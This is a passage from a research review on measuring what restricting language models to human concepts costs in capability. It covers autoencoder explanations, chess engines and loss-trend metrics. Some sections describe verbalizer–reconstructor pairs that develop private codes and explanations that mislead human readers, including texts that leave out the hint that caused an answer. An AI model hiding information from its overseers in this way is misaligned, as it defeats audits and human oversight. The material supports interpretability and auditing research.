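Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run interventions with their texts. In one, the prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Odd answers became much more common when the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the texts and moved the activation in the corresponding direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows the words pick out a state that influences the answer, but leaves open whether that state is a belief about rewards, as the researchers suggest. The evidence also comes from the intervention,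 not the reconstruction score.

This objection matters more for auditing than for measuring capability cost. A human-concept constraint limits what information can get through, and a text that identifies an activation passes that information on. The cost estimate is wrong when the reconstructor decodes the words in a way that people would not.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule out explanations that mislead human readers. If the verbalizer swapped "hot" and "cold" in every text and the reconstructor swapped them back, every score would stay the same, but a person would read the opposite of the intended meaning.

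Denamganaï then tested what an outside reader could learn from the texts for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. On the scale used, 0% is the score of a reader given shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect score. Readers scored 58 to 74% for Qwen at identifying which conversation an activation came from. A language model reading the texts scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma at distinguishing a true account of the conversation from closely matched false ones. The same model scored 92 to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

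Some of that detail may be missing from a single activation, so the texts may not account for the whole difference. In a further test that avoids this problem, a simple linear classifier could detect from the activation whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, but the texts never mentioned the hint.

### Private codes

If the verbalizer and the reconstructor share a code, words can carry information unrelated to their usual meaning, which is a form of leakage. This is a realistic possibility, since in some of Anthropic's early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while variance explained rose.

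Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the finished autoencoders by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their snippets and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time. This is good evidence against codes in phrasing or word order, but a code in the content could survive. For example, if naming the wrong king helps the reconstructor, the French translation will still contain that name.

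Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose true content was known exactly. In all five standard training runs, reconstruction came to depend on false wording. To show that this wording was a private convention, Dingeto had a separately trained reconstructor read the same texts. The coded wording then mattered in 8–23% of cases, down from 53–89%, while true claims kept their effect.

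Results from real autoencoders are more mixed. Denamganaï found private conventions for Gemma but not for Qwen, and readers had trouble with the texts of both. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in texts from the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The test has low sensitivity, but even if it missed three-quarters of the claims that matter, the true share would be under 10%. Paraphrasing the texts did little harm to the reconstruction score, while masking their content words made it collapse. For this autoencoder, the score seems to depend mainly on the text's general subject.

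Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that chosen facts are easy to read from its activations. For Pythia-160M, making 64 chosen words readable added about 0.010 nats to the loss, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.034. Making 512 words readable, with ten times the weight on readability, added 0.14 to 0.20 nats. These figures measure the increase in loss when the model can still use everything else in its activations. Restricting it to the readable content could increase the loss much more.

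### Longer training and usefulness for audits

If variance explained tracked how much useful content the texts contain, more training should make them steadily more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on Qwen3-8B with tasks modelled on safety audits. Every score improved in the first 100 training steps, but over the next 400 the results diverged:

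- The texts became better at revealing a secret word the model had been trained to hide, and concepts the researchers had injected.
- They didn't get better at revealing a blogger's age or whether a misleading hint had caused an answer.
- They became worse at revealing the period of a book and the method behind a mathematical answer, although reconstruction kept improving.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about the tasks on which performance stayed flat. For the tasks on which it got worse, the information may be present but contribute little to reconstruction, so the limited space in the text goes to other content. Rewarding true claims for a final 50 steps made the texts substantially more accurate, and the only drop was in sensitivity to injected concepts. Using that reward throughout a longer run made the texts vague.

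Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that scores on all five of their tests improved with training. But Opus 4.6 did best on four of them, although it had the lowest variance explained of the three Claude models. The texts are clearly useful at their current accuracy. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports that an auditing agent found the hidden motive of the grading-bias model in 12 to 15% of attempts with the texts and in under 3% without them. Neither result shows that variance explained is a reliable guide to how much a person could learn from a text.

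### What the score bounds

A measured score is a lower bound on what the best possible writer and reader could achieve with texts of the same length. A score of 0.75 means that, apart from sampling error, English-looking text can carry at least 75% of the variance at that layer, and better training might raise the score.

The bound covers any way of using words, including private codes, and text can carry a lot of coded information. If each token carries 2.5 nats, about Gemma-7B's loss on ordinary text, then 500 tokens carry about 1,800 bits. That is three times what a sparse autoencoder can convey by choosing 64 active latents out of 18,432. If words must keep their ordinary meanings, the score is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It can be too high because the reconstructor relies on a code, or too low because the verbalizer leaves out things people could easily express.

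To derive a capability cost from this, researchers would need to splice rebuilt activations into every position, measure the loss and convert it to a share of compute retained. They could do this first with the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer, and then with an independent one trained only on accurate descriptions. If the loss were much higher with the independent reconstructor, even after allowing for its weaker training, much of the first reconstructor's success would come from conventions that people don't share.

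## Gaps in task performance

A language model's loss is an average over all tokens, so a constraint can destroy an ability that depends on a few of them while hardly changing the loss. Measuring task performance directly avoids this problem, but task scores are noisier than losses and often have a ceiling. Chess is a useful test case because its rating scale has no fixed maximum and because programmers spent decades writing human chess concepts into software before neural networks replaced those concepts.

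### Costly errors on rare tokens

Suppose a constraint raises the loss by 2 nats on one token in a thousand and doesn't change it on the rest. The average loss rises by 0.002 nats. With the losses listed earlier for Gemma-2-2B, the fraction of loss recovered would be 99.98%. On a reference curve with a slope of 0.08 nats per e-fold, the share of compute retained would be 97.5%.

But a 2-nat rise in loss divides the probability of the correct token by about 7.4. A program of 5,000 tokens would contain about five affected tokens. If the unconstrained model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it gets all five right 59% of the time. The constrained model gives each a probability of 12% and gets all five right about once in 37,000 attempts.

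Restricting a model to human concepts could plausibly raise its loss on only a few tokens and still hurt its task performance. Predicting common words and simple grammar requires only familiar concepts, while the tokens that depend on concepts humans haven't named may be the ones that decide the next step of a proof. The restriction could also raise the loss on many tokens without breaking any programs, for example by making the model slightly worse at guessing which synonym a writer chose.

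### Keeping 80% of task performance

Recovering 80% of the loss is easy under zero ablation, as the earlier comparison of Pythia models showed. Keeping 80% of a model's performance on a hard task is usually much harder. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of programming problems, and each problem takes 50 independent decisions that must all be right. The model gets 99.3% of its decisions right. To solve 80% as many problems, a constrained model must get 98.8% right.

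Chen and colleagues' results on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, fit this argument. With an autoencoder spliced in, Gemma-2-2B kept 79% of its above-chance accuracy, although a similar autoencoder for the same model recovers 98.8% of the loss. Task scores can also show whether the concepts cover what is new in a model. If the previous generation solves half as many problems as the new model, a constrained version that keeps 80% of the new model's score must have kept some of the improvement.

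Keeping 80% of performance may be easier on some tasks. Where people do as well as the model, human concepts are evidently enough to reach that level, even if the model uses a different method. A narrow task, such as classifying restaurant reviews, may also need very few concepts.

Small drops are hard to detect. A score near 50% on 1,000 problems has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and scores near 100% have the ceiling problem described for completeness scores.

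### Elo ratings

The Elo system rates players by their results, counting a win as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, as Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, whether the ratings are 1,500 and 1,600 or 3,500 and 3,600.

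The Elo scale has no upper limit, but draws shrink the rating differences between strong programs. Developers of Stockfish, a free chess program stronger than any human player, note that the best programs draw nearly every game against each other from balanced openings. In their example, a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws is a convincing victory but amounts to only about 60 Elo. Testers often start games from positions that favour one side, which produces fewer draws and larger Elo differences.

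### Stockfish's two evaluations

A chess program searches through possible sequences of moves and scores the positions it reaches. Until 2020, Stockfish calculated this score with a formula that experts had written from human concepts, including material (the value of the pieces), king safety, mobility, threats and space. In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network called NNUE, which works from basic inputs instead. They trained it on the scores that a moderately deep search had given to millions of positions.

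For a while, users could switch between the two evaluations in the same program, which allowed a nearly matched comparison. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports two such tests, with 100,000 games in total. Other figures compare Stockfish 11, the last release without the network, with Stockfish 12, the first with it. They come from *Useful data*, a page of the project's measurements, and the Computer Chess Index (2026), a rating list.

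| Comparison | Conditions | Elo gain from the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation switched | 10 seconds per game, one processor thread | 93 |
| Evaluation switched | 20 seconds per game, eight threads | 89 |
| Stockfish 11 to 12, *Useful data* | 5 seconds per game, three sets of openings | 174, 174 and 217 |
| Stockfish 11 to 12, Computer Chess Index | Short, long and very long games | 168, 105 and 90 |

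The gains between releases are mostly larger because Stockfish 12 had other improvements too. In the release announcement, the Stockfish team credits both the network and "associated tuning of the engine as a whole". The first two rows are therefore the better estimate of the difference between the evaluations.

Draws affect even those two rows. The neural version won 2.8 games for every loss in the first test and 4.8 in the second, but its Elo lead was slightly smaller in the second because 61% of those games were drawn, compared with 45% in the first.

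### The gap in thinking time

In chess, the counterpart of the compute-equivalent gap is the extra thinking time the weaker version would need to match the stronger one. In the forum thread *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020), Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival program Komodo, gave an unmeasured guess that Stockfish 11 would need to be three to four times as fast to match Stockfish 12.

Switching only the evaluation probably has a smaller effect. In older tests listed in *Useful data*, eight times the thinking time added about 393 Elo in 10-second games and 218 Elo in one-minute games, an average of 131 and 73 Elo per doubling. At those rates, a gap of 90 Elo is equivalent to 1.6 to 2.4 times the thinking time, so using the hand-written version is like cutting thinking time to roughly 40 to 60%.

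The gap in Elo and the gap in time can move in opposite directions. The project measured both for Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17, which each rely on a network. With one set of openings, Stockfish 17's lead fell from 108 Elo in 10-second games to 72 in one-minute games. But to draw level, Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 in the shorter games and about 16 times as much in the longer ones. The figure of 16 is an extrapolation, because Stockfish 17 was still ahead at the largest handicap tested, which was eightfold. The shrinking Elo gap between Stockfish 11 and 12 in longer games is therefore weak evidence that deeper search makes up for missing concepts.

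### Search speed, tuning and learned weights

The network takes longer to run than the formula. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the neural version examined about half as many positions per second. Tests at equal time include this slowdown, as a measure of capability cost should. If both versions examined the same number of positions, the gap would grow by about the Elo gained from doubling the number of positions examined, to roughly 160 to 220 Elo.

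Tuning effort is a more serious confound. By 2020, the developers had tuned the formula for years, while the network was new. They then froze the formula and kept improving the network. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, Ben Krik reported that Stockfish 16, from 2023, was only 30 to 40 Elo stronger without its network than the last pre-network version. On the Computer Chess Index, the full Stockfish 16 is 357 Elo above Stockfish 11 in short games. These figures suggest that the neural version's advantage in short games had grown from about 90 Elo to roughly 300. This growth doesn't show that the capability cost of human concepts rose, because the developers had stopped improving the formula and had tuned the search to suit the network.

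The network may also use only familiar concepts and weigh them better than the formula does, for example by learning how much a bishop is worth in each kind of position. To test this, one could train a second network on the same positions with only the formula's terms as inputs. Its lead over the formula would come from better weighting, and its shortfall against NNUE would come mostly from information that the terms leave out.

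In July 2023, Stockfish's developers deleted the classical evaluation formula, which by then evaluated only positions where one side had a nearly decisive material advantage. *Remove classical evaluation* reports a loss of about 2 Elo, based on three tests of 100,000 games each. This figure measures how much the formula added to a program that already had the neural network, and a program restricted to the formula would lose far more Elo.

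Stockfish 11, which evaluated positions using only human concepts, was far stronger than any person. The Stockfish team estimated that on an ordinary four-core computer it could match the human world champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. The restriction applied only to evaluation, and the search could still examine millions of positions. A system confined to human concepts in one component can therefore be superhuman overall and still perform substantially worse than an unconstrained one.

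### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or concepts. Its network estimates who will win and suggests moves, and a search uses both. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether linear formulas could predict human concepts from the network's activations. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation. Formulas applied to the middle layers of a trained network explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score.

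That result shows that AlphaZero's activations contain much of Stockfish's judgement. But the capability lost under a human-concept constraint depends on how much of AlphaZero's judgement the human concepts contain. That could be far less, because a network could represent everything in Stockfish's formula and much more.

McGrath and colleagues also made predictions in the more relevant direction, from human concepts to AlphaZero's estimate of the result. Their model was

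v̂ = tanh(w·c + b),

where c is a list of concept values, w holds their weights, b is a constant and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. They fitted it to 100,000 positions at each of many stages of AlphaZero's training. Material gained weight first, followed by king safety, threats and mobility, while space mattered little. When they used only piece counts, the weights settled close to the values that beginners learn for each piece.

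They used these weights to describe how AlphaZero's play developed. Sensible weights don't show that the predictions are accurate, so a measure of capability cost would need the prediction error on new positions. An even better measure would be the drop in Elo when AlphaZero's search uses the predicted values in place of its own.

Evaluations can disagree for reasons other than missing concepts. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of these where the prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such a threat because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search doesn't, so its network has to look ahead a little.

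### Measuring the novelty of AlphaZero's concepts

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack. They chose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines it had considered. They defined the concept as the sparsest direction in activation space that scored the chosen line at least as high as the others at every step. If the plan was to avoid something, the direction had to score the chosen line at least as low at every step.

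They then filtered the candidates in two ways, first by whether a concept could be taught. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same moves as the final one, on examples of the concept and checked whether it improved on new examples. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They then found the main directions along which each set of activations varied. The novelty score of a concept vector v is

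(error in rebuilding v from k human-game directions) − (error in rebuilding v from k AlphaZero-game directions).

The second filter kept only concepts whose score was positive for every k tested, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" also reports the number of independent directions in the network's representations of AlphaZero's games and of human games, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts in each. In the last layer before the network splits into its two outputs, AlphaZero's games had 8,269 independent directions and human games had 7,857, a difference of 5%. The raw board positions had almost the same number in both sets (728 and 730), so the difference doesn't come from more varied positions.

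This is evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't, but it measures human vocabulary only indirectly, because both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network. If a human game reaches a position that activates one of AlphaZero's concepts, the concept counts as familiar even if neither player noticed it. An unusual mixture of familiar ideas can also count as new. The score also doesn't show how much a concept contributes to AlphaZero's strength. Finding that out would require removing the concept from the activations and measuring the change in Elo.

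Schut and colleagues also tested whether people could learn the concepts. Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on them, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%. Each percentage is based on only 12 or 16 puzzles. In total, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 after. The later puzzles may have been easier, and there was no control group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. Still, the result suggests that people can learn some of the missing concepts.

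Many of the concepts combined known ideas in ways that broke the usual rules of good play, such as giving up a queen for long-term advantage. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people largely in which concepts it gives weight to in a position. If so, better weighting of familiar concepts may explain much of its advantage, as it may for Stockfish's network.

### Reasoning in one language

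Developers have tested a mild constraint of this kind on language models that reason in writing. When DeepSeek trained its R1 model by reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning mixed languages and became hard to read. DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. Its 2025 paper on R1 reports that the reward slightly reduced performance. In a comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, scores with the reward were similar in mathematics and slightly lower in coding.

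The model trained with the reward, so little of this drop should come from a failure to adapt. But the reward discourages language mixing without forbidding it, and the model uses human words whether or not it mixes languages. The drop is therefore weak evidence of what a model would lose if it had to give up concepts that no language has words for.

Stricter tests have given conflicting results. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that preventing a trained model from switching languages lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 5.6 percentage points. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script could improve accuracy. Both teams restricted the language only when the model generated its answer, so their results also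 depend on how well each model had already learned to reason in the required language.

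## Which metrics could detect a growing cost across model generations

The capability cost of restricting a model to human concepts can grow in one unit and shrink in another, even when both figures are calculated from the same losses. Researchers testing whether the cost is growing therefore have to choose a unit first. They also need comparable measurements on each generation of models, a reference curve that accounts for new algorithms, and less noise than most published experiments have had.

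### One gap in several units

Consider an invented family of models with the reference curve

L(C) = 1.7 + 0.8·C^(−0.15).

Three generations use 1, 10 and 100 units of training compute. In each generation, a constraint raises the loss by exactly 0.1 nats, and zeroing the activation gives a loss of 12 nats.

| Measure | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without the constraint | 2.500 | 2.266 | 2.101 |
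| Loss with the constraint | 2.600 | 2.366 | 2.201 |
| Gap in nats | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gap in perplexity | 1.28 | 1.01 | 0.86 |
| Fraction of loss recovered | 98.95% | 98.97% | 98.99% |
| Gap as a share of the loss above the floor | 12.5% | 17.7% | 24.9% |
| Share of compute retained | 46% | 34% | 23% |

The gap in perplexity shrinks because 0.1 nats always multiplies perplexity by the same factor, and perplexity is falling. The fraction of loss recovered rises slightly because the intact model's loss moves further from the ablated loss. The share of compute retained halves because the reference curve flattens, so making up 0.1 nats takes 2.2 times the compute in the first generation and 4.4 times in the third.

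Now suppose that the share of compute retained stays at 46% instead. The gap then remains 12.5% of the loss above the floor, so it shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07 to 0.05 nats, and the fraction of loss recovered rises from 98.95% to 99.49%. On this curve, the gap has to shrink by 29% with each tenfold increase in compute to keep the share of compute retained constant. If it shrinks by only 15%, that share falls even though the gap in nats is smaller.

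If all the generations lie on one reference curve and the unconstrained loss falls from one generation to the next, a widening gap in nats means that the share of compute retained also falls. A widening gap in nats is therefore a stronger finding than a falling share of compute retained.

### The case for each unit

Nats measure the information the constrained model fails to use, and can be calculated without a reference curve. In the example, the constraint loses the same amount of information per token in every generation, and the share of compute falls only because the curve flattens. Someone asking whether models are moving away from human concepts could reasonably conclude that nothing has changed.

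For a developer deciding whether to keep the constraint, a constant gap in nats can still become a growing competitive disadvantage if later improvements bring valuable new abilities. The second generation improves on the first by 0.234 nats, but the third improves on the second by only 0.165, so the constraint cancels 43% of the first improvement and 60% of the second. The share of compute retained reflects this growing disadvantage.

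The extra compute needed to make up the gap can grow even when the share of compute stays constant. At 46%, it is about 1.2 units in the first generation and 119 in the third, which is the same proportion of each training budget but a hundred times as much hardware and electricity.

Measuring the cost in nats or compute doesn't show which abilities a constraint removes. Task scores do, although they depend on the choice of tasks. It seems best to report all three, and to state the unit in any claim that the cost is growing.

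### Conditions for a fair trend

Researchers should either keep the concept vocabulary fixed or state in advance how they will extend it, for example by spending the same number of hours naming concepts for each generation. If they add concepts whenever the gap looks large, the gap may stay flat only because the vocabulary keeps growing. Plotting vocabulary size beside the gap would show whether this is happening.

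Each generation's encoder also needs equal training effort, which is hard to define. In their GPT-4 work, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an autoencoder needs to converge grows roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. An autoencoder with ten times as many latents therefore needs about 4.5 times as many tokens, and about ten times as much computation per token. Training every autoencoder on the same number of tokens would undertrain the larger ones and make the capability cost appear to grow.

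Matching the token count also does not account for repeated activations. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) treats the number of different activations an autoencoder sees and the total number of activations presented to it, including repeats, as separate variables. The safest approach is to train each encoder with several levels of training effort and compare the gaps that remain once more effort stops helping.

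The metric also needs a rule for setting the number of active latents in each model. A fixed number restricts larger models more tightly, as in the Pythia measurements, but letting the number grow with the model's width loosens the constraint, since people would have to follow more concepts at once.

The capability gap is comparable across generations only if the constraint is equally strict in each one. If later models send more information through a residual channel, the gap can shrink while the named concepts matter less. Fixed overheads, such as the Guide Labs concept module, can also create an apparent improvement because they take up a smaller share of larger models. Madsen and colleagues estimate that the module would take up less than 1% of the parameters at frontier scale.

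Comparing loss per token across models requires the same text and the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If a new tokenizer fits 10% more text into each token, a model that predicts the text equally well has 10% more loss per token, and a gap of 0.10 nats between two models becomes 0.11. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises this concern about OpenAI's loss history, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Measuring loss in nats per byte of text avoids the problem.

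A capability loss is harder to detect on a benchmark where models already score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives each model one capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then predicts accuracy with a logistic curve. On such a curve, a capability loss that lowers a score from 50% to 27% would lower a score of 98% only to 95%. The method puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, so it could compare constrained and unconstrained models from several generations. However, it assumes that a single number describes capability, and a constraint might damage only a few abilities.

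The tasks should also include problems that only the newest generation can solve. Suppose an older model solves 600 of 1,000 problems, and its successor solves those 600 and 100 more. Under the constraint, the successor solves 620, or 89% of its original score. But if the older model could also solve 595 of those 620, the successor has solved only 25 of the 100 new ones.

Luck exaggerates that drop, because the successor probably solved some of the 100 by chance. The fair baseline is a second attempt by the unconstrained successor. If it then solves 85 of the 100, the constrained version keeps 25/85, or 29%, of the new ability.

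### Algorithmic progress and the reference curve

New generations usually use better algorithms as well as more compute. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that set new performance records. Training compute alone therefore isn't enough to rank generations by capability, and a reference curve fitted to last year's models may not fit this year's.

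Suppose new algorithms make each unit of compute six times as effective. The third generation in the example then needs 16.7 units instead of 100 to reach a loss of 2.101 nats. With the same 0.1-nat gap, the share of compute retained is still 23% on the new curve, because both points have shifted by the same factor. On the old curve, the constrained loss of 2.201 nats corresponds to 22.7 units, or 136% of the compute the new model used, so the constraint would seem to improve the model.

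A new curve for each generation solves this problem, but the curve may change shape as well as position. If the exponent rises from 0.15 to 0.18 and the losses and the floor stay the same, the share becomes 29% instead of 23%. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one algorithm saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Small reference models would show little of that benefit, so the curve needs points close to the new model's own compute.

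Progress on ordinary models may also not transfer to constrained ones. If new algorithms make ordinary training six times as efficient each year and constrained training only four times, the share of compute retained falls from 46% to 30% to 20% over two years, even if the vocabulary is as adequate as before. Matched training would show a growing cost, but researchers would have to put comparable work into constrained methods to learn whether that growth was avoidable.

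### Converting compute into time

A compute gap can be expressed as the time that algorithmic progress would take to close it. Ho and colleagues used the relation

capability = k·ln(training compute) + b,

where b rises as algorithms improve. Across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, k averaged 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

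At that rate, closing a tenfold gap takes about 1.3 years (ln 10 / ln 6). That would be the lag for the GPT-4 autoencoder, which retained 10% of the compute. The shares of 46%, 34% and 23% in the invented example correspond to lags of about 5, 7 and 10 months.

The conversion assumes that the constrained developer's compute stays fixed and that new algorithms help constrained models as much as ordinary ones. It also assumes that a gain on benchmarks corresponds to the same amount of compute as a gain in loss, and that efficiency improves equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues also make the last assumption because they lack the data to test it.

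The rate is also very uncertain. Separate estimates from the three LLaMA families put the yearly gain at about 5, 4 and 20 times, which gives lags of 1.4, 1.7 and 0.8 years for a tenfold gap. Ho and colleagues report a full range of 1 to 50 times a year. The lag is seven months at the top of that range, while the gap never closes at the bottom because a gain of 1 times a year is no improvement.

Constrained models would lag by less in calendar time, because the frontier also advances through more compute. A tenfold change in compute corresponds to 0.39 units on the capability scale, and frontier models gained 0.55 units a year. A constrained model with a tenfold compute disadvantage would therefore match the frontier of about 0.7 years earlier.

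### Loss trends at OpenAI and Anthropic

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss history in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) and proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes losses for 13 models on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. A loss gap of 0.1 therefore equals 4.5 years of progress at the earlier rate but less than 8 months at the later one. This means a lag measured in years can change sevenfold even if the constraint and the loss gap stay the same.

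These figures plot loss against release date, but calculating the share of compute retained requires a curve of loss against compute. They also cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own curve and stressed that pretraining loss doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems.

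Models with nearly identical losses can have very different capability scores. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, lists three OpenAI models with losses between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's internal capability index, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, with scores of 130, 133 and 140.

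Researchers who test a splice in the pretrained model could therefore miss that the constraint reduces capability more with each generation. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to use concepts people lack, removing those concepts might undo much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 while barely changing the loss on ordinary text. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. For generations like these, researchers would have to apply the constraint to the finished model and measure its performance on tasks.

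### Larger models need larger dictionaries

In the GPT-4 autoencoder study, Gao and colleagues directly measured how model size affects reconstruction by training autoencoders with 32 active latents on GPT-4 series models of different sizes. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same squared error. Their exponent was also worse, so adding latents reduced the error more slowly.

This could mean that larger models rely on concepts further from human ones, or only that they use more concepts. If a small model distinguishes 10 species of bird and a large one distinguishes 1,000, the large model needs a hundred times as many entries for birds, even though every species has a name. A large model may also track more familiar concepts at once. If 60 of them matter at one token, an autoencoder with 32 active latents can't represent each one separately.

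Another possible explanation is the geometry of the activations. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 *Gemma Scope* autoencoders covering all 68 layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The benefit of a larger dictionary varied between layers of the same model. Geometric measures, including the activations' intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways they vary locally), predicted this variation better than layer depth did.

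Zaher and colleagues also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces, which contained no concepts. A surface's dimension determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while its curvature determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. A worse exponent can therefore come from the shape of the data.

An autoencoder can need many latents to represent a concept people already have a name for, such as the time of day. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, and the autoencoder can use only one latent at a time. With 12 latents in evenly spaced directions, the squared error is about 2% of the activation's squared length. With 24, it is about 0.6%, roughly a quarter as much. If the activation varied in two independent ways instead of one, doubling the number of latents would only halve the error.

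Researchers could tell these explanations apart by choosing dictionaries that give the same error for each model and comparing the share of latents that people can name accurately. A falling share across generations would be evidence that the models' concepts are becoming less human. Researchers could also rebuild the activations from the names alone and track the loss.

*ScopeSAE* (2026), a newer comparison across model sizes, has a different limitation. It covers four Llama and Qwen models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and lets the number of active latents grow with model width. The fraction of loss recovered was above 1 for every model, so splicing in the reconstruction lowered the loss. *ScopeSAE* also reports that larger models contain more factors that its dictionary can separate.

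Since a reconstruction adds no information, the lower loss must reflect how well the later layers use it on the test text, rather than an especially complete vocabulary. The improvement was largest in the smallest model, so the trend could look like a growing cost of interpretability, even though the measured cost was negative throughout.

### How many models and how little noise?

If each measured gap has a standard error of about 0.01 nats, five model sizes across a hundredfold range of compute would probably be enough to detect a compute multiple that rises by 20% with each tenfold increase in compute. This estimate uses the invented reference curve. The multiple in the example rises faster, by about 42% per tenfold increase.

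Detecting the rise requires precise loss measurements because small errors in loss become large errors in compute. On this curve, an error of 0.01 nats changes the estimated share by about 7% of its value at C = 1 and about 14% at C = 100. The table gives the largest standard error in each gap that still gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level. These values hold if the reference curve and the size of the noise are known, and the noise in nats is the same at every budget.

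| Rise in the multiple per tenfold compute | 3 sizes, 100× range | 5 sizes, 100× range | 9 sizes, 100× range | 5 sizes, 10,000× range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| 20% | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

Three sizes look almost as good as five only because the table treats the noise as known. If researchers have to estimate the noise from the scatter around the fitted line, the slope must be 12.7 standard errors from zero with three sizes, 3.2 with five and 2.4 with nine. Repeating some of the training runs would give a separate estimate.

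Each gap is also the difference between the losses of two training runs. If the runs vary independently, each loss must have a standard error about 30% smaller than the table's figure. Testing both models on the same text removes much of the sampling error, but not the variation between runs.

Current experiments are at best almost precise enough. Dingeto's interval for the cost of making 64 words readable in Pythia-160M implies a standard error of about 0.0125 nats. That would be enough to detect the 42% rise, but not quite enough to detect a 20% rise over a hundredfold range. Extrapolation is much less precise. Madsen and colleagues' prediction for Steerling-8B was off by 0.11 nats, slightly more than the whole gap in the example.

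An error in the floor can also create a false trend. Suppose the true share of compute retained is constant at 46%, but researchers set the floor at 1.8 nats instead of 1.7 and adjust the exponent to match the slope at C = 10. The estimated share then falls from 48% to 43% between the first and third generations. The multiple therefore appears to rise by about 6% per tenfold increase in compute, which is small compared with 42% but not with 10%.

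Ho and colleagues used simulations to study a related problem: whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI capabilities. When the simulated data had no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average. With eight times as much noise, it took about four times as long to detect a real acceleration. A monitoring programme for capability cost should therefore run similar simulations before anyone acts on its alarms.

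### Comparing the metrics

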